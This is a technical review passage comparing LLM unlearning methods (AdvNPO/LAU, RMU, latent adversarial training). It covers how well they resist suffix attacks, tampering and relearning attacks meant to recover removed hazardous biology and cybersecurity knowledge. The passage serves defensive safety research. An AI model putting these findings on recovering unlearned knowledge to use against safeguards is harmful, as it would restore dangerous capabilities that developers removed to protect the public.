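Suppose an attacker compares a forgotten article with one that no model has trained on. The AUC is the share of such pairs in which the forgotten article is less familiar to the unlearned model. At 0.5 the attacker is only guessing, and near 0 the forgotten article is nearly always more familiar. The model that never saw the articles has an AUC of 0.47, so AdvNPO-KLR's score of −82.2% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.08, which means an attacker could still pick out the forgotten article in roughly 92% of pairs. MUSE's target is a score between −5% and 5%. All the other LAU versions scored −95% or worse, and AdvNPO without a retain loss scored −95.5%, compared with −25.4% for plain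 NPO.

### Resistance to optimised suffixes

Yuan and colleagues tested AdvNPO's resistance to DUA on ten unlearned models. They built the attack's suffixes using either the original Llama 3 or the unlearned model itself. The attack raised the scores of ordinary unlearned models nearly twice as much as those of the LAU models.

Suffixes built on the original model were about as effective as any against ordinary NPO, but they achieved little against AdvNPO, even after 100 rounds of optimisation. Keeping the unlearned model's weights private would therefore offer some protection with AdvNPO.

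Yuan and colleagues report only how much scores changed under attack, so the final scores have to be estimated. A rough estimate favours LAU. Ordinary NPO models started at about 40 on plain questions and rose by up to 15 points. If AdvNPO models started near 19, as AdvNPO-KLR did in the main experiment, and rose by about 8, they would have ended at about 27, far below where the NPO models started. This is a guess, because the paper does not say which retain loss the attacked models used.

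The test covers only the within-query setting, which was the most effective against ordinary NPO, so a good result there is encouraging for the other settings. The lack of any relearning attack is a more serious gap. Yuan and colleagues also did not run DUA against AdvGA, the version that did worse on RWKU's own adversarial questions.

### Would more training have done the same?

AdvNPO forgot more than NPO but also damaged more neighbouring knowledge. Training plain NPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would probably do the same. Showing that the perturbation itself helps would require training plain NPO until its neighbour score matched AdvNPO's, then comparing how much each had forgotten. Yuan and colleagues trained every method on RWKU for one epoch and did not make this comparison.

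On Llama 3, ordinary NPO-KLR removed 31.5 points of knowledge about the target and lost 10.0 points on the neighbour set, a ratio of about 3.2. Adding LAU removed another 25.9 points and lost another 8.2, which is the same ratio, so AdvNPO may have just unlearned more than NPO without improving the trade-off. The ratio improved from 2.8 to 4.2 with GDR, but worsened from 2.9 to 2.1 without a retain loss. On Llama 3.1, NPO-KLR removed 24.8 points and lost only 0.4 on the neighbour set, whereas adding LAU removed another 20.7 and lost another 8.6. This doesn't prove that LAU is inefficient, since removing the last of the target knowledge may do more damage to neighbouring knowledge whatever the method.

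Jin and colleagues' more thorough run of plain NPO on Llama 3, which lasted three epochs, offers a rough substitute for the missing comparison.

| Change from the original Llama 3 | Forget set | Neighbour set | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPO, three epochs (Jin and colleagues) | −53.4 | −18.1 | −12.3 |
| AdvNPO-KLR, one epoch (Yuan and colleagues) | −57.4 | −18.2 | +1.6 |

AdvNPO-KLR forgot 4 points more than plain NPO while losing almost the same amount of neighbouring knowledge. This is a much smaller advantage than the 25.9 points in the main results. It did clearly better on factuality. The retain loss can't fully explain this, because AdvNPO without one also kept its factuality score, although it lost 24.3 points on the neighbour set. The two experiments used different sets of targets and probably different learning rates, so the 4-point difference could easily disappear or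 grow in a direct test.

Such a test would take little extra work, because Jin and colleagues already plotted forgetting against neighbouring knowledge for NPO at several stages of training. The same plot for AdvNPO would show whether it forgets more for the same loss of neighbouring knowledge. Running DUA on NPO and AdvNPO models with matching scores would also show whether AdvNPO resists suffixes because of the perturbation or only because it has forgotten more.

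## How does it compare with RMU and latent adversarial training?

Yuan and colleagues did not test LAU against Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a well-known method that also works on a model's activations, or against latent adversarial training (LAT), the general technique LAU builds on. A comparison therefore has to rest on how the methods work and on other researchers' tests of closely related methods, which add latent perturbations to GA, NPO or RMU.

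### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with a test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge closely related to dangerous information without revealing the dangerous information itself. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

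RMU picks one layer of the model and a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. It then minimises a forget loss and a retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \|h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \|h_\theta(t) - h_{ref}(t)\|_2^2\right]$$

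Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the chosen layer's activation vector for token $t$, $h_{ref}(t)$ is the same vector in the original model, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text. The first term pulls the activations on all forget-set text towards a single point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. A large $c$ puts that point far from where activations normally lie, which makes the forget-set activations hard for later layers to process. The second term keeps activations on retain-set text near their values in the original model. It has the same purpose as KLR but compares activations instead of predictions.

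RMU thus trains the activations towards a target, whereas LAU attacks the activations during training and still trains on the probability of the answer. RMU needs much less compute because it has no inner search and changes the weights of only three layers. Its forget loss also reaches zero when the activations arrive at $c\,\mathbf{u}$, whereas gradient ascent has no natural end point. But unlike LAU, RMU does not train the model to resist attacks that push the activations back towards their old values.

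On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But RMU also damaged neighbouring knowledge, removing introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material.

### From untargeted to targeted perturbations

Researchers used latent adversarial training on image models before they applied it to language models. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted form, in which the perturbation $\delta$ makes the desired answer $y$ as unlikely as possible. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted form, in which $\delta$ makes a particular unwanted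 answer $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta}\; -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta}\; -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)$$

When a model should refuse a dangerous request, an untargeted perturbation is optimized to prevent the refusal, even if the model outputs nonsense, while a targeted one is optimized to produce a harmful answer. LAU uses targeted perturbations, with the forgotten text as the target $\tilde{y}$.

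In July 2024, a month before LAU appeared, Sheshadri and colleagues posted a paper that applied targeted LAT to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), to hidden triggers planted in a model, and to unlearning. Their GA-LAT has the same two-level structure as AdvGA, so Yuan and colleagues weren't the first to unlearn under targeted latent perturbations. The earlier paper has no counterpart to AdvNPO, however.

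The two gradient-ascent methods minimise different losses. AdvGA minimises $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the forgotten text, while GA-LAT minimises $-\log(1-p)$ for each token, which cannot fall below zero. A model computes each token's probability from a raw score, the logit, and the slope of the loss with respect to that logit shows how strongly training pushes the token's probability down. The slope is $1-p$ for GA, so the push is strongest when the token is already unlikely, whereas it is $p$ for GA-LAT, so the push fades as the token becomes unlikely.

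Suppose training has lowered a token's probability to 0.01 and a perturbation raises it to 0.5. The size of the gradient on that token's logit then rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in GA-LAT but falls from 0.99 to 0.5 in AdvGA. A perturbation that revives a forgotten answer therefore restarts training in GA-LAT, much as it can in AdvNPO, whereas AdvGA's gradient was already large without it. So good results for GA-LAT are weak evidence that AdvGA works.

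Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturbed four layers spaced through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each, while LAU perturbs one early layer. They tried several perturbation sizes in every experiment and mixed in ordinary training on general instructions to keep the process stable. Their forget sets were documents on biology and cybersecurity, while LAU's main experiments used passages about famous people. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested unlearning with multiple-choice questions and relearning attacks, neither of which Yuan and colleagues used.

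### Lower scores before and after relearning

On Zephyr-7B, adding LAT to GA lowered the biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to chance. It did not further damage general ability, as the score on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, was 32.1% with LAT and 30.2% without. Adding LAT to RMU also lowered the hazardous-knowledge scores, but it reduced the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the AGIEval score by 2.1.

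Sheshadri and colleagues then let each model relearn from two forget-set examples. Averaged over GA and RMU and over both subjects, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. The individual results show that these percentages depend a good deal on where each model started.

| Method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
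|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, biology | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
| GA-LAT, biology | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |

Relearning restored exactly as many points to the RMU model with LAT as without it. It closed a smaller share of the gap with LAT only because that model started lower and so had a wider gap to close. Part of the difference in starting scores is also meaningless, since 24.4% is already below chance. On biology, GA-LAT regained more points than GA. That comparison is slightly unfair to LAT, because the GA model had returned to the original score and had little room to improve further, while GA-LAT remained seven points short.

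These scores are averages over three runs, and some are noisy. After relearning biology, RMU scored 50.3% and RMU-LAT 43.0%, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that LAT made these models forget more is stronger than the evidence that it made the forgetting harder to undo.

### A test in which LAT made RMU worse

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested the resulting models against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which directly changes a model's activations or weights. RMU with LAT scored worse than RMU alone before and after the attacks.

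| Model | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |

The attacks raised the two models' scores by nearly the same amount. The best prompt attack added 8 points to RMU and 7 to RMU with LAT, and the best tampering attack added 31 and 32. LAT was at a disadvantage before any attack. The cybersecurity results on Zephyr-7B are consistent with this, because LAT changed how much the model initially forgot, but relearning restored the same number of points with or without LAT. The two studies disagree about whether LAT makes the model forget more initially, and neither gives clear evidence that it reduces how much knowledge is recovered.

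Three of the researchers, including Stephen Casper, worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with LAT is an unlikely reason for the disagreement. The choice of model could be a reason, since the earlier study used Zephyr-7B. Tuning could be another, since settings that suit RMU may not suit RMU combined with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues found LAT sensitive to the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and chose the size by trying several. Che and colleagues list the same settings for RMU with and without LAT and give no perturbation size.

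How they chose checkpoints could also matter. They saved eight during each method's training and reported the one with the highest "unlearning score", which rewards a low WMDP result and penalises lost ability, with fluency making up half of the ability measure. The chosen RMU-LAT model was slightly more fluent and slightly better on MMLU than the RMU model, so it may simply have unlearned less. As with NPO and AdvNPO, a fair test would compare models that had lost the same amount of general ability. Results also varied enough between runs in the earlier study that a gap of six or seven points could shrink or disappear if they repeated the training.

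Results from AGTAO, which delays its latent attacks until training has settled, give some support to the tuning explanation. In tests by its developers, Li, Zhang and colleagues, it preserved more general ability than either LAT or RMU. If badly timed perturbations disrupt unlearning, a poorly tuned version of LAT could well do worse than no LAT at all. However, the developers ran this comparison to promote their own method, and it doesn't show what went wrong in the RMU-LAT run.

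### NPO with LAT

The method most similar to AdvNPO in any of these tests is a version of NPO with LAT, one of fourteen unlearning methods that Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. They trained models to forget 400 questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 of those questions and tested it on others from the forget set.

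In the table, the score before relearning is the average of four measures of remaining knowledge, and the score after relearning is ROUGE-L. Lower is better for both, but they are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

| Method | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 8B model, before | 8B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 31.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 25.1 |
| NPO with LAT | 31.3 | 31.0 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
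| NPO with weight perturbations | 62.0 | 44.7 | 79.4 | 48.8 |
| RMU | 38.9 | 46.9 | 22.4 | 44.7 |

Adding LAT to NPO made almost no difference. Scores after relearning were also close on a 1B model, at 34.8 for NPO and 34.2 with LAT. One experiment on that model, with a forget set half the size, showed a large gap, with 26.7 for NPO and 47.2 with LAT. Three other variants of NPO also scored about 46 or 47 in that experiment, so plain NPO's low score looks like an outlier.

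The result counts against LAT but is weaker evidence about AdvNPO than it first appears. NPO and NPO with LAT were also nearly identical before relearning, whereas AdvNPO's scores on RWKU were less than half of NPO's. A perturbation strong enough to matter would normally change how much the model forgets, so the one used with LAT may have been too weak to have any effect. Yin and colleagues do not report its size or which layers they perturbed. Their experiment shows that adding LAT to NPO doesn't automatically protect against relearning, but it doesn't show what a stronger perturbation would do.

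It also contains the closest comparison between RMU and a method like AdvNPO. On the 8B model, RMU had removed more knowledge than NPO with LAT before relearning, but more of the knowledge came back. RMU scored 44.7 after relearning, compared with 25.4 for NPO with LAT. Plain NPO did just as well against RMU, so LAT does not explain the difference. The 1B model kept more of its general ability under RMU, scoring 0.57 on TOFU's utility measure, compared with 0.34 under NPO with LAT.

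### Why resisting perturbations may not stop relearning

Yin and colleagues trace much of NPO's weakness to the way its training signal fades. They measure how firmly a model has rejected a forgotten answer by its margin, the difference in log-probability between the correct token $y_t$ and the most likely wrong one:

$$m_\theta(t) = \log p_\theta(y_t) - \log \max_{v \neq y_t} p_\theta(v)$$

They measure the margin at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. On the 8B model, the average margin was −2.36 after NPO and −2.19 after NPO with LAT, so the correct token was roughly a tenth as likely as the most likely alternative. In a model that had never seen the forget set, the average was −4.93, which makes the correct token less than a hundredth as likely. Across the fourteen methods and three model sizes, 41 of 42 unlearned models had a higher margin than the model that had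 never seen the data. They call this pattern the margin cliff.

With NPO, the weight on a forgotten answer fades during training, so the loss pushes the answer down less and less. The retain loss keeps pushing the other way, because questions in the forget and retain sets share much of their wording, and suppressing one answer disturbs the others. Training settles where the two forces balance, with the forgotten answer still fairly easy to recover, and more epochs with the same loss don't change that.

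A latent perturbation can only delay this, because the training signal still fades once the answer is unlikely under every perturbation within the limit $\kappa$. Someone who fine-tunes the model is not bound by $\kappa$. Yin and colleagues therefore add a margin-based loss that doesn't fade in the same way. On the 1B model, this lowered the average ROUGE-L after relearning from 41 to 18 but also cut the utility measure from 0.27 to 0.11, so some of the added resistance may come from general damage to the model.

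A fading forget loss can't be the only cause of relearning. RMU's forget loss doesn't fade as the answer becomes unlikely, yet models trained with RMU relearned more readily than those trained with NPO at all three sizes. For RMU and some other methods, Yin and colleagues assume the balance that produces the margin cliff instead of deriving it from the loss.

A more general reason is that perturbations change activations, while fine-tuning changes weights. LAU's perturbation at layer 4 tests whether the layers above it can still produce the forgotten answer with their current weights, but fine-tuning can change those weights. Training against perturbations may therefore leave the information in the model, where a small update can make it recoverable.

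Che and colleagues' attack results fit this distinction. Among their 65 unlearned models, those more vulnerable to latent perturbations also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks, which supports LAU's premise that disturbing activations can substitute for a search over prompts. The correlation was weaker for a separate set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning on biology text differed from the other attacks in their analysis, and for 64 of the 65 models, the best such fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of their own five prompt attacks.

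Fan, Jia and colleagues' *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* takes the more direct approach of perturbing the weights during training:

$$\min_\theta \; \left[\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \epsilon)\right] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

The inner maximisation looks for a small weight change $\epsilon$, of length at most $\rho$, that restores the forgotten knowledge. The outer minimisation then looks for weights at which no such change helps much. This is sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. It matches a relearning attack better than LAU does, because the attack also changes the weights, although fine-tuning can move them further than $\rho$.

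In Yin and colleagues' tests, NPO with these weight perturbations did worse after relearning than plain NPO, scoring 48.8 on the 8B model compared with 25.1. But it had hardly unlearned anything before the attack, when its score for remaining knowledge was 79.4, compared with 30.4 for plain NPO. So we can't tell from this test whether the weight perturbations would have protected a model that had actually forgotten.
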